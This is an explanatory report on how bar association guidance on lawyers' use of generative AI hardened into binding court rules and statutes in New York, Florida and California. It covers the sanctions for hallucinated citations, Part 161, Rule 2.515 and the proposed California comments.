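# How professional guidelines on AI use become binding law

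## What professional guidance is and how it can become binding

Professional guidelines on AI are advice from the bodies that represent, license or train a profession on how its members should use AI systems at work. Bar associations, arbitration institutions and medical regulators began to publish them in 2023, soon after chatbots came into wide use. By then, lawyers had started to file court papers with hallucinated citations, which are references to cases that an AI system has invented or misdescribed. Guidelines across professions broadly advise members to check what the system produces, protect confidential information and remain responsible for the result. Most of this advice was not binding at first.

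Courts, licensing bodies, legislatures and contracting parties have made parts of professional guidance on AI use binding, sometimes almost word for word and sometimes after heavy changes. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are now in a similar position. They publish voluntary safety frameworks, and legislatures have begun to write laws about those frameworks.

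### Soft law and hard law

Soft law is lawyers' term for written standards that set expectations but that no court or regulator can enforce directly. *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) lists professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and certification programmes among its examples. Hard law means rules backed by legal sanction, such as statutes, court rules and licensing rules. Hardening is the process by which the content of a soft-law text becomes binding on someone.

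The boundary is less sharp than the two words suggest. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, split the "legal" quality of a rule into three properties, each a matter of degree and each able to vary without the others:

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds people. The treaty on diplomatic relations, under which nobody may violate an embassy's archives, binds the states that signed it. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies do not bind anyone.
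- **Precision** is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it covers. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise and "do not drive recklessly" is not.
- **Delegation** is the extent to which a third party, such as a court or an agency, has authority to interpret and apply the rule. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but its signatories gave almost no authority to any outside body.

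A statute that caps emissions of a particular pollutant scores high on all three and is among the hardest forms of law, while a bar association's advice to use AI responsibly scores low on each.

Abbott and his co-authors had treaties in mind, and they would call a binding but vague treaty soft. For professional guidance, it is more convenient to call a text soft only while it binds nobody. Their three properties still help to show which of them changed when a text hardened. The ozone treaties mainly gained precision. The 1985 Vienna Convention already bound its parties, in general language, and the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules two years later. When professional guidance hardens, obligation has to increase, while the wording may become more precise, become less precise or stay the same.

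Precise wording is not always stricter in practice. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A "drive slowly" sign may slow them down more than a speed limit of 55. Vague standards can also work well where strong courts can decide what they require. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade" and leaves judges to decide what that covers.

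### Who writes the guidance

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary association of US lawyers. It can expel a member, but it cannot stop anyone from practising law. The New York State Bar Association (2026), which is also voluntary, posted a notice in July 2026 that it neither licenses nor disciplines lawyers, and it referred people with complaints to the grievance committees of a state court.

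The State Bar of California, despite its nearly identical name, is a licensing body. It has legal power to admit, discipline or expel members of a profession, although the state supreme court has the last word on disbarment. The colleges of physicians and surgeons in Canada's provinces do the same job for doctors. Guidance from a licensing body is soft law. Someone who ignores it risks discipline, but usually not for ignoring the guidance itself, because the body has to show that the person broke a rule. The State Bar of Arizona, for example, dismisses a charge if the conduct did not violate the professional rules made by the Arizona Supreme Court, according to its *What can't the State Bar investigate?*

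Another group is private dispute-resolution bodies, such as the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators in London. It trains and accredits arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom the parties to a dispute choose in place of a judge. The Institute can discipline its members under its code of conduct, but it has no power over a company or law firm that disregards one of its guidelines in an arbitration, unless the parties or the arbitrators have made that guideline part of the case.

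### Five routes to binding force

None of these bodies can make its own advice general law, so someone else usually has to act. This happens in five main ways.

| Route | Who must act | What changes legally | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Parties, insurers or accreditors, who make the guidance a condition of an agreement | Departing from it becomes a breach, or a ground for losing cover or accreditation | The other party, if necessary through a court or arbitral tribunal |
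| Court rule | A court with power over its own procedure | Everyone who appears before the court has a duty to comply | The judge, who can reject a filing, order costs or impose a fine |
| Licence | The licensing body, or the court that makes its rules | Departing from it can amount to misconduct | Disciplinary bodies, with penalties from a reprimand to loss of the licence |
| Negligence | An injured client or patient who sues, and a court that accepts the guidance as evidence | No new rule; the guidance helps to show what a careful professional would have done | A civil court, which awards damages |
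| Statute | A legislature, which copies the text, adapts it or refers to it | Everyone whom the act covers has a duty, whether or not they belong to the profession | The regulator, public prosecutor or court that the act names |

The contract route is the easiest to start because it needs no public authority. Marchant points out that insurers can require a risk-management programme before they cover a firm, as some did for nanotechnology, and that business partners, research funders and journals can set similar conditions. The weakness of this route is that it binds only firms that agree to the conditions, and a firm that objects can look for another insurer or partner, if there is one.

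Unlike the other routes, negligence law can give a guideline legal effect without anyone adopting it. A negligence lawsuit depends on the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that the law expects of a professional. Marchant argues that a company's failure to follow a well-known voluntary standard could count as evidence that it did not take reasonable care. Even binding professional rules work this way in a malpractice suit. Under the rules that North Dakota Courts publish, breaking one is a basis for discipline but does not by itself give a client a right to sue, though it "may be evidence of breach of the applicable standard of conduct". A guideline can therefore affect what a lawyer pays in damages even if it is non-binding.

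Statutes apply most widely and involve the most rewriting of the guidance. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. A legislature can also endorse guidance without making it binding. In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution "expressing support" for the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 that conference participants had agreed on the year before. Marchant cites this as a possible early sign of hardening into law, which seems generous because the resolution imposed no duties on anyone.

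Marchant also describes a mechanism that fits awkwardly among the five because it would leave the code itself voluntary. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it. The law would punish the broken promise, so a company that had promised nothing would not be liable on this basis.

### How US lawyers come under binding rules

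The states regulate American lawyers, and in nearly every state the highest court makes the rules. The American Bar Association (ABA) drafts the *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, and its policy-making assembly, the House of Delegates, approves them. Each state's court may then adopt, change or ignore them. The preface to the Model Rules describes the ABA's standards as "models of the regulatory law governing the legal profession". The House approved the Model Rules in 1983, and at the time of that preface all but eight jurisdictions had based new professional standards on them.

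Borrowing of this kind is much older than AI. Some of the rules that courts now enforce against lawyers began as a teacher's advice to students. The ABA's first code, the Canons of 1908, drew mainly on the Alabama Bar Association's 1887 code. Alabama's drafters had taken much of that code from lectures that a judge, George Sharswood, published in 1854, and from fifty resolutions in an 1836 textbook by David Hoffman.

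Each model rule comes with numbered comments. In the version that the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes, the comments are guides to interpretation and only the text of the rule is authoritative. The Kansas Supreme Court goes further, at least in form. Its *Kansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) adopts the rules and comments together as the court's own standards and makes violating them a ground for discipline.

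Ethics committees also issue guidance. The ABA has had a committee that publishes opinions on professional conduct since 1922, and many state and local bars have one too. These advisory opinions interpret the existing rules, often in answer to a question about a new practice. They do not bind courts, but a lawyer who faces a complaint has a good argument if they followed the relevant opinion and will have to explain themselves if they ignored it. Because a committee can issue an opinion without waiting for a court to amend the rules, opinions tend to be the first official guidance on a new technology.

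### The technology comment of 2012

The best-documented case of professional guidance becoming binding before generative AI concerns a nine-word addition to a comment on Model Rule 1.1. The rule requires lawyers to be competent, and the comment, now Comment 8, already said that they should keep up with changes in the law and its practice. In August 2012 the House of Delegates added the phrase "including the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology".

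The change had no legal force until a state adopted it. LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, a running list by the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi, records the adoptions. Delaware approved the comment in January 2013, five months after the ABA's vote, and at least 21 states had adopted it by the end of 2015. Adoption then slowed, and Hawaii became the fortieth state in August 2021, nine years after the vote. The District of Columbia and Puerto Rico followed in 2025, when ten states had still not adopted it.

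The count of forty slightly overstates the comment's adoption. In New York, according to LawNext, it was adopted by the state bar association, which disclaims any role in discipline, so the comment has a weaker footing there than in Kansas. The wording also varies between states. North Carolina limited the duty to technology relevant to the lawyer's own practice. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) notes that some states chose less stringent versions, and quotes New Hampshire's. The bar there thought that the ABA's text might assume more time and resources than many lawyers have, so it asked them only to keep "reasonably abreast".

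In California, an advisory opinion preceded the state's own comment on technology by more than five years. A 2015 State Bar opinion cited the ABA's comment, which had no force in California because the state had not adopted it, and concluded that litigators must be competent in e-discovery, the search and exchange of electronic documents, or work with someone who is. According to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended California Rule of Professional Conduct 1.1 (Competence)*, a group studying online legal services recommended a technology comment to the bar's board in March 2020. The comment was approved in February 2021.

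Courts can depart from the ABA's wording when they adopt a duty of technology competence, as the District of Columbia Court of Appeals did in April 2025 when it accepted a proposal that the D.C. Bar had sent it in 2020. According to LawNext's *D.C. Adopts Duty of Technology Competence for Lawyers* (2025), competent handling of a case there now includes the use of "methods, procedures, and technology meeting the standards of competent practitioners". The ABA's phrase describes a continuing duty to keep informed, while the District's version applies to a particular case and measures the lawyer against other lawyers, which brings it closer to the test in a negligence suit. Neither the bar nor the court explained the choice in any detail.

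New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected the comment but made training in technology compulsory, according to the notice from New Jersey Courts (2025). The court's own committee on AI and the law had recommended both. NJSBA (2024), from the New Jersey State Bar Association, supported the training and urged the court not to adopt the comment. This is not simply a softer requirement, because it is easier to check whether a lawyer has taken a required course than whether a lawyer has kept abreast of "benefits and risks."

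The comment's vagueness is the main reason not to overstate what it achieved. Adoption made it more binding and gave disciplinary bodies and courts something to apply, but the text never became more precise. It names no technology and no step that a lawyer must take, and by 2021 courts and regulators had offered little concrete direction on what competence meant for AI tools. In most states, lawyers who began to use chatbots in 2023 had a binding duty to understand them but almost no official guidance on how to meet it.

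## New York and Florida: from bar opinions to statewide court rules

American lawyers lacked official advice on chatbots in 2023. The Florida Bar issued an opinion in January 2024, and the New York State Bar Association, the ABA and the New York City Bar Association followed between April and August. All four texts were advisory. By mid-June 2026, New York and Florida each had a statewide court rule that responded to AI in legal filings. The two rules cover only a small part of the advice, dealing mainly with hallucinated citations and leaving out most of what the bar bodies had written about clients.

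### Mata v. Avianca and judges' orders on AI

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca* after they filed a ChatGPT-generated brief that cited nonexistent judicial opinions. The sanctions came under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, according to Florida Bar News' *AI missteps in court filings prompt Florida Bar rules review*. Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a paper in a federal civil case certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule long predates chatbots, and the judge needed no AI-specific rule to impose sanctions. The judge also wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance, in a passage quoted in The Florida Bar's *Florida Bar Ethics Opinion 24-1* (2024).

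Similar incidents followed in federal courts in Georgia and New Mexico that October, and in a second New York case by December. In March 2024 a federal court in Florida suspended a lawyer for a year. He had told a grievance committee that he "may have used artificial intelligence" to draft his filings and had been unable to check the citations.

Some federal judges responded with standing orders, which apply to every case on a judge's docket. Judge Michael Baylson of Pennsylvania required anyone who had used AI "in any way" in preparing a paper to disclose it and certify that they had verified every citation. Other courts let filers certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of the paper or that a person had checked the AI's text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

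A task force of the New York State Bar Association (2024) called such orders "problematic". Lawyers who had to disclose their use of AI might reveal work product, their confidential preparation for a case. Baylson's order also referred to "artificial intelligence" in general, so it might have covered the software lawyers use to sort large sets of documents before giving them to the other side. The task force also complained that judges were writing these orders regardless of existing rules on the same concerns, though it expected the wording to improve as judges came to understand the technology.

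The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certification rule for its own cases and abandoned it in 2024. Tim Chinaris, a law professor at Belmont University, told a Florida Bar seminar that June that the court did so after opponents argued that the rule was unnecessary.

The opponents had support from *Park v. Kim*, which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, decided in January 2024. A lawyer in that case had missed two deadlines and then filed a brief citing a state court decision that AI had invented. The judges concluded that they could impose sanctions without a local rule because Rule 11 already covered the conduct. Chief Judge Mark Klingensmith of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal thought that many federal judges had written their own orders because they were unsure whether they could impose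 sanctions without one. Once appeals courts had settled that question, a special rule added much less.

### What the bar bodies advised in 2024

The Florida Bar approved Opinion 24-1 on January 19, 2024. Its committee reasoned largely by analogy to Florida's existing rules on paralegals and other nonlawyer assistants, and advised lawyers to treat generative AI in much the same way. Lawyers should have policies for its use, review what it produces and take responsibility for the result. A lawyer "must verify the accuracy and sufficiency of all research" that the AI performs, and may not delegate to it the negotiation of claims or any other task that calls for a lawyer's own judgement.

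The committee drew on an older opinion about cloud storage for its guidance on confidentiality. It said lawyers should find out whether the provider keeps what they type, whether it has an enforceable duty to protect that information, and whether the tool is "self-learning", meaning that it learns from users' inputs and could reveal them to others. The committee recommended getting the client's informed consent before disclosing any confidential information to an outside provider. A firm that runs its own system and discloses nothing to a third party does not need consent.

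The advice on fees is the most detailed. Lawyers can charge a client the actual cost of using an AI tool if they tell the client first, preferably in writing. If they cannot work out how much of a subscription relates to that client, they must treat it as overhead. They can bill for the time they spend on research and drafting with AI, but they should not bill for learning how to use it, and they must not inflate their hours to make up for the time it saves. Under the advice on advertising, a chatbot on a law firm's website must identify itself as an AI program, and a firm cannot claim that its AI is better than a competitor's unless the claim is objectively verifiable.

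Opinion 24-1 is therefore fairly precise, but it creates no obligation of its own. It is marked "Advisory ethics opinions are not binding." The law firm RumbergerKirk's commentary, *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the Bar's procedures, under which an opinion is "not the basis for action by grievance committees".

The New York State Bar Association formed its task force in July 2023. According to *New York State Bar Association Task Force To Address Emerging Policy Challenges* (Alexander, 2023), it did so partly because lawyers and other professionals had relied on false research from ChatGPT. The association's governing body approved the task force's report on April 6, 2024 (*NYSBA Warns Of Risks To Confidentiality Posed By AI*, Law360, 2024). The report's guidelines give brief advice on each of fifteen rules of professional conduct.

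Some of New York's guidance goes further than Florida's opinion. Even when a client has consented, a New York lawyer should get an assurance that the provider will protect the client's information and keep it separate from other clients', and should check periodically whether the provider's practices have changed. Lawyers should consider mentioning AI in the engagement letter (the contract with the client) and asking the client to acknowledge it. The task force also noted that not using AI could affect whether a lawyer's fee was reasonable, if the tool would have made the work much more efficient.

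The ABA's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, its first formal opinion on generative AI, on July 29, 2024. Law360's *ABA's 1st Generative AI Opinion Points Attys To Ethical Duties* (2024) reported that the committee advised that the duty of competence requires lawyers to understand the benefits and risks of any generative AI tool they use, and to keep up as those change. The opinion also covers confidentiality, fees, communication with clients and supervision.

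The New York City Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 2024-5 nine days later. According to the NY Daily Record (2024), the committee followed the California bar's chart format and wanted to give lawyers "guardrails and not hard-and-fast restrictions". Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2024-5*, a software vendor's summary, lists client consultation, candour to courts, meritless claims, fees and discrimination among the opinion's subjects.

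None of the four bodies asked for a new rule on AI. The New York task force wrote that it preferred educating judges, lawyers, students and regulators to creating new laws, but it did propose expanding the 2012 official comment on technology. The expanded comment would have required lawyers to know which generally available tools could improve their service, decide whether AI would help a particular client and understand roughly how the tools work. This would have been a heavier duty than the original one to keep abreast of technology. Bad Faith's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice* (2026), an article in a legal newsletter, describes the task force's position as a decision to reaffirm the existing rules and write nothing new, which is correct about the rules but not the comments.

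The Florida Bar also asked for new comments to its rules, which its special committee on AI had proposed before it requested the ethics opinion. The Bar published the proposals, nobody responded, and the state's highest court adopted them on August 29, 2024. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Rules Regulating the Florida Bar* (2024) adds "generative artificial intelligence" to the duty to understand technology, and its comment on confidentiality warns that such tools may create risks. Two other comments ask lawyers to consider safeguards when their firms and assistants use these tools.

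The court rejected parts of the Bar's petition, including a proposal to delete "zeal" from the description of a lawyer's duties. The AI comments contain none of the specific advice in Opinion 24-1, such as to verify research or check a provider's data policy. Florida Bar News described comments to the rules as "aspirational".

### New York: Part 161

Judge Joseph Zayas, the chief administrative judge of New York's courts, set up an advisory committee on AI with more than 40 members in April 2024. In October 2025 the courts adopted an interim AI policy that required their own judges and staff to take training and use only approved tools, such as Microsoft Copilot Chat. The committee published its first annual report, which was 154 pages long, in January 2026. The report included a proposed model rule on how lawyers and litigants use generative AI in court papers, according to the New York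 State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026).

The committee rejected both a ban on AI and a duty to disclose its use. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026), the committee thought the best protection against hallucinations was "a certification, implicit in the act of signing the paper", that the paper contains nothing false or fictitious. New York's rules already attached such a certification to every signature. A lawyer who files an invented case breaks that promise whichever tool produced it, and the court doesn't need to know about AI use if the lawyer has carefully checked the result.

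This is a good argument that courts already had the power to punish hallucinated citations. Bad Faith reports that in January 2026, before any statewide rule on AI, a New York appeals court sanctioned a lawyer $7,500 for a brief with six fictitious cases. The argument is weaker on prevention, because that lawyer's signature had carried the same certification. Disclosure would at least tell judges and opponents which papers to check first. A state senate bill, S2698, would require disclosure and a certification that a person had reviewed the document. The bill dates from January 2025 and had not advanced when the newsletter's article appeared in spring 2026.

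Zayas signed the new rule on March 25, 2026, with the consent of the courts' Administrative Board, and it took effect on June 1. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) adds a Part 161 to the court rules, with four short sections and an appendix:

- **Application.** The policy covers all courts in the state system, in civil and criminal cases.
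- **Definitions.** "Artificial intelligence" means, in short, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define. A "paper" is a document that a lawyer or party prepares for submission to a court. Evidence is excluded and has separate rules.
- **Policy.** Courts "should not" prohibit AI in preparing papers, provided that people meet the duties that already apply to anyone who submits them. Because those duties apply with or without AI, courts should not make people disclose that they used it.
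- **Model rule.** A court "may, in its discretion" adopt its own rule on AI, and the order encourages it to use the model in Appendix A.

The model rule's definition of AI is as broad as the one the State Bar's task force had criticised in Baylson's order. The breadth matters less here because it only means that the lawyer has to check the paper, whereas in a disclosure rule it determines what the lawyer has to disclose.

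Appendix A has the more demanding text. Under the model rule, anyone who uses an AI tool to prepare a paper "is expected to understand that tool's capabilities and limitations". They must carefully review the paper and independently make sure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". By signing, they certify that they did the review and that the paper contains no such material. If the court finds otherwise, it can sanction them or take other remedial action. Most of this spells out what a signature already certified under New York's existing rules. The main addition is the explicit duty to review the paper.

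The model rule binds filers only where a court adopts it. The New York State Bar Association's notice to members, *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), gives the impression that the duty to review is part of the statewide rule, but that duty appears only in the order's appendix. The notice correctly adds that individual judges can adopt the model rule, write their own AI rules or do nothing.

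Part 161 therefore did not make practice uniform. Some New York judges ask lawyers to identify the paragraphs of a brief that AI drafted, while others ask for a one-line certification. *Bad Faith* concludes that the state deliberately approved these differences. Statewide, lawyers gained a policy that favours letting them use AI, and their existing duties still apply.

### Florida: Rule 2.515

In Florida the first proposal for a court rule cited the Bar's opinion directly. On February 20, 2024, a month after the Bar approved Opinion 24-1, the judges who lead Florida's appeals courts wrote to two of the Bar's rules committees, asking them to consider amending Rule 2.515, which sets out what people represent to a court when they sign a filing. Klingensmith, who signed the letter, told Florida Bar News that the judges wanted the court system "to speak with one voice". They suggested, among other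 changes, that a signature should certify that the filer had prepared the document consistently with the ethical obligations in Opinion 24-1, including competence and candour.

This would have been an unusually direct way to make an advisory opinion binding. Lawyers would have stated in every filing that they had complied with duties set out by the Bar's committee, and a judge could have punished a false statement. The subcommittee that took up the letter considered something more conventional. Some members wanted to copy the language of federal Rule 11 into Rule 2.515, while others thought Rule 11 did not go far enough. Judge Matt Whyte, who favoured copying it wholesale, told colleagues that he believed in "shamelessly adapting" whatever worked elsewhere. He noted that lawyers already knew Rule 11 and that many court decisions had interpreted it.

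While Florida had no statewide rule, local courts wrote their own. In April 2026 the chief judge in Palm Beach County signed the Fifteenth Judicial Circuit's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The order required anyone who used generative AI for a court document to disclose it on the face of the filing, name the program and certify that they had independently checked every factual assertion, legal authority and citation. It counted Lexis+ AI and the drafting assistant in Westlaw as generative AI, but not Westlaw Precision or spelling checks. It opened by citing the state Supreme Court's 2024 comments on generative AI, which the Bar had drafted.

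The order lasted about two months. On May 28, 2026, the state Supreme Court amended Rule 2.515 on its own motion, without publishing a proposal first, and all seven justices agreed. Signers already represented that they had read the document, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds to support it, and that they were not filing it to cause delay. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) adds a fourth representation, that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". It applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves.

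If a filing does not live up to any of these representations, the court may impose sanctions, either on its own initiative or because a party asks. It must first give the signer notice and a chance to be heard. The rule lists the possible sanctions as:

- a reprimand
- contempt
- striking the document
- dismissal of the proceedings
- costs
- attorneys' fees
- other sanctions

A companion order that Florida's Supreme Court issued the same day displaced the local rules. Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz called them "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but wrote that they had created a patchwork of obligations. From June 15, 2026, when the amendment took effect, Florida courts may not require anyone to disclose AI use or to make a separate certification about it, whether by local order, court policy or a judge's practice. They can still warn people about the risks of AI and regulate how their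 own employees use it. New York's chief administrative judge, by contrast, had left the matter to each court's discretion.

The new representation does not mention AI, so a lawyer who invents a case without AI violates it too. AI appears only in the court's opinion and in the official commentary, which explains that the amendment mainly replaces the local orders with a uniform rule. The representation about good grounds is limited to the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief", but the one about citations has no such limit. Under the text as written, lawyers who honestly believed that a fictitious case was real have still made a false representation, though judges can decide not to punish them.

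The Florida rule is narrower than the local orders in one respect, because its new representation covers only legal authorities, while the Palm Beach certification also covered facts. An invented fact would fall under the older, looser requirement of good grounds. New York's model rule covers fabricated "other material" as well as cases and statutes, so it would apply to an invented witness quotation in a brief.

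### Which duties became court rules

How closely the court rules follow the bar bodies' advice varies by duty. In the table, "nothing" means only that the court rule does not address the point.

| Duty | Bar guidance in 2024 | New York, Part 161 | Florida, Rule 2.515 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate citations | Verify all research that AI performs | Under the model rule, signers certify that they reviewed the paper and that it contains nothing fabricated; binding where a court adopts it | Signers represent that authorities exist and are accurately cited; binding statewide |
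| Understanding the tool | Know its benefits and risks | Under the model rule, users are "expected to understand" it | Nothing, but a 2024 comment on competence mentions generative AI |
| Telling the court about AI | The New York task force criticised judges' disclosure orders | Policy against requiring it, though judges have discretion | Courts may not require it |
| Confidentiality | Check what the provider does with data; in Florida, preferably get the client's consent | Nothing | Nothing, but a 2024 comment warns of the risk |
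| Fees | Do not bill for time that AI saved or, in Florida, for learning to use it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Client communication | Consider mentioning AI in the engagement letter; chatbots must identify themselves | Nothing | Nothing |
| Supervision | Supervise other lawyers and staff who use AI | Nothing | Nothing, but 2024 comments suggest considering safeguards |

Neither court copied the bar's wording, even for citations. The Florida Bar had described a process in which the lawyer verifies the AI's research, whereas the Florida court specified a result and left the method to lawyers. New York's model rule covers both, since signers certify the review and its outcome. Both courts also extended the duty to people without a lawyer, whom bar association guidance does not cover.

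The rest of the advice is not binding, but it interprets rules on fees, confidentiality and supervision that bound lawyers before AI and still do. A lawyer who puts a client's secrets into a public chatbot probably breaks the confidentiality rule regardless of the advice. The advice matters more where the older rules do not clearly settle a question, such as whether to divide a monthly subscription among clients or how often to check a provider's terms.

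Citations were probably the easiest part to turn into a court rule because a judge sees them. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, and the court itself loses time when it does not. Overbilling and leaks of confidential information happen between lawyers and clients, and often neither the client nor a judge notices. Florida's Supreme Court also makes the rules of professional conduct, so it had the authority to address confidentiality and supervision in rules, but in 2024 it chose to address them in comments.

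### What followed

Lawyers continued to file hallucinated citations. By August 2026 a Florida appeals court had sanctioned another lawyer, whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. The court also referred the lawyer to the Bar, which could also lead to action against the lawyer's licence.

On October 31, 2026, the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has twenty guidelines and a long commentary. At 96 pages, it is much longer than the 2024 version. The 2024 version required lawyers to make sure that AI-assisted work by nonlawyers was accurate, but it had no entry for candour to the court. The 2026 version has a guideline on "Candor, Accuracy, and Court Submissions" and about nine pages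 of commentary on candour. Court rules may therefore have started to influence professional guidance, as well as the other way round, though two more years of sanctions cases would be enough to explain the addition. The 2026 version also adds guidelines on recording conversations and on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human prompting.

By August 2026 a New York City Bar committee had called for a national framework on AI within the ABA's Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The committee's premise was that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment". Two years earlier the City Bar's ethics committee had warned that new rules could hold back developments. The proposal would have to go through the same slow process in the ABA and the state courts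 as the 2012 technology comment. In the meantime, the City Bar continues to issue advisory opinions, such as *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026), which covers the use of AI to record and summarise conversations with people who are not clients.

The Florida Bar has drafted an advisory opinion on agentic AI. Robert (2026) reported on December 3, in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, that under the draft AI agents should never take depositions (the questioning of witnesses under oath before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. Opinion 24-1 had already ruled out delegating negotiation and legal judgement to generative AI. The new draft focuses more on what an agent does when nobody is watching each step. It describes an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar and assigns other agents to read emails, transcribe meetings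 and notify the people invited, with separate risks in each task.

The drafters also recommend telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. Lawyers should warn clients that their own chats with an outside AI service may not be protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps lawyer-client communications out of evidence.

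Rule 2.515 would cover a brief that an AI agent wrote, because a person still has to sign it, but not an agent that read the wrong client's emails. The Bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on the draft opinion in the second week of December 2026, and the board of governors would probably hold a final vote in spring 2027. If the board approves it, the opinion will be advisory, like the one on generative AI.

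## California lawyers: from practical guidance to statute

The State Bar of California advised lawyers on generative AI in November 2023, before any of the bar bodies in New York or Florida. At the request of the California Supreme Court, it has since been trying to move that advice into the official comments on the state's rules of professional conduct. In December 2026 the proposed comments were still open for consultation. The state legislature started later but finished first, passing SB 574, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. The act gives lawyers statutory duties on AI, but takes most of its wording from the courts and very little from the Bar.

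### The 2023 guidance and the Supreme Court's letter

The Bar's ethics committee, the Standing Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct (COPRAC), wrote its 2023 *Practical Guidance* as a chart that set existing duties beside advice on how to meet them when using AI. Lawyers were to understand a tool reasonably well before using it, correct its output and never delegate their professional judgment to it. They had to anonymise client information and keep confidential material out of any tool without adequate security. They could bill for time spent writing prompts and checking output, but not for the time the tool saved. The committee described the guidance as guiding principles rather than "best practices".

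In an August 22, 2025 letter from its executive officer, the Supreme Court directed the Bar to consider whether to add the guidance's principles to the comments on the rules, so that lawyers across the state would know about them. It also directed the Bar to consider adding guidance on newer developments, including agentic AI. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), a staff report to the Bar's trustees, reproduces the letter.

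The court had asked only about comments, and Mohebbi and Brewer confirm that the text of the rules would stay the same. Some accounts overstated the request. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, wrote that the court had told COPRAC to draft formal ethics rules, and LawNext (2026) expected the changes to make duties on AI "part of the enforceable rules". California treats comments differently from Kansas. Under rule 1.0 of its Rules of Professional Conduct, they guide interpretation and are not a basis for discipline. The blog post *California’s Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations*, from Indisputably, concludes that the proposed comments create no new ethical duties.

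Comments would still carry more weight than the current guidance because the state's highest court would have approved them. A disciplinary judge deciding whether a lawyer used AI competently could then rely on an official reading of the rule. The Bar is already acting against lawyers without them. In April 2026 it publicised three discipline matters that involved AI misuse and fabricated authorities in court filings. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reports that, in another case over citations that AI had allegedly invented, a State Bar judge refused to refer the lawyer to an alternative discipline programme.

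### The proposed comments on six rules

COPRAC approved its first set of proposals on March 13, 2026, and took comments until May 4. It revised three of the six proposals on June 12 and opened another comment round, which closed on August 6. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the March version, and its *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) gives the June wording in full.

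| Rule | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Competence | Lawyers must independently review and verify any AI output they use in representing a client | Lawyers must exercise professional judgment over all aspects of their AI use, and verify authorities they cite to clients and other parties |
| 1.4 Communication | If AI use creates a significant risk or materially affects the representation, lawyers must tell the client enough to make informed decisions | Lawyers must keep evaluating whether they need to tell the client about AI use |
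| 1.6 Confidentiality | Lawyers "reveal" information if they expose it to a tool and so create a material risk of improper access or use | The risk must be "substantial"; lawyers should consider data retention, model training, security and who has access |
| 3.3 Candour to the court | Lawyers must check that cited authorities exist and are accurate, including any that AI supplied | Unchanged |
| 5.1 Managing lawyers | Firms' managers must make reasonable efforts to set policies on AI | Unchanged |
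| 5.3 Nonlawyer staff | Lawyers must instruct and supervise staff in their use of AI | Unchanged |

The State Bar of California attributed the revisions to public comments, without saying whose. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reported that the revisions raised the threshold for confidentiality violations and broadened the competence requirements. The competence comment is broader in that it now covers what a lawyer types into a tool as well as what comes out, but it is also looser, because "exercise professional judgment" is a weaker requirement than "independently review, verify". The change to client communication is larger. The March version required lawyers to inform clients in certain circumstances, while the June version required them only to consider whether to do so.

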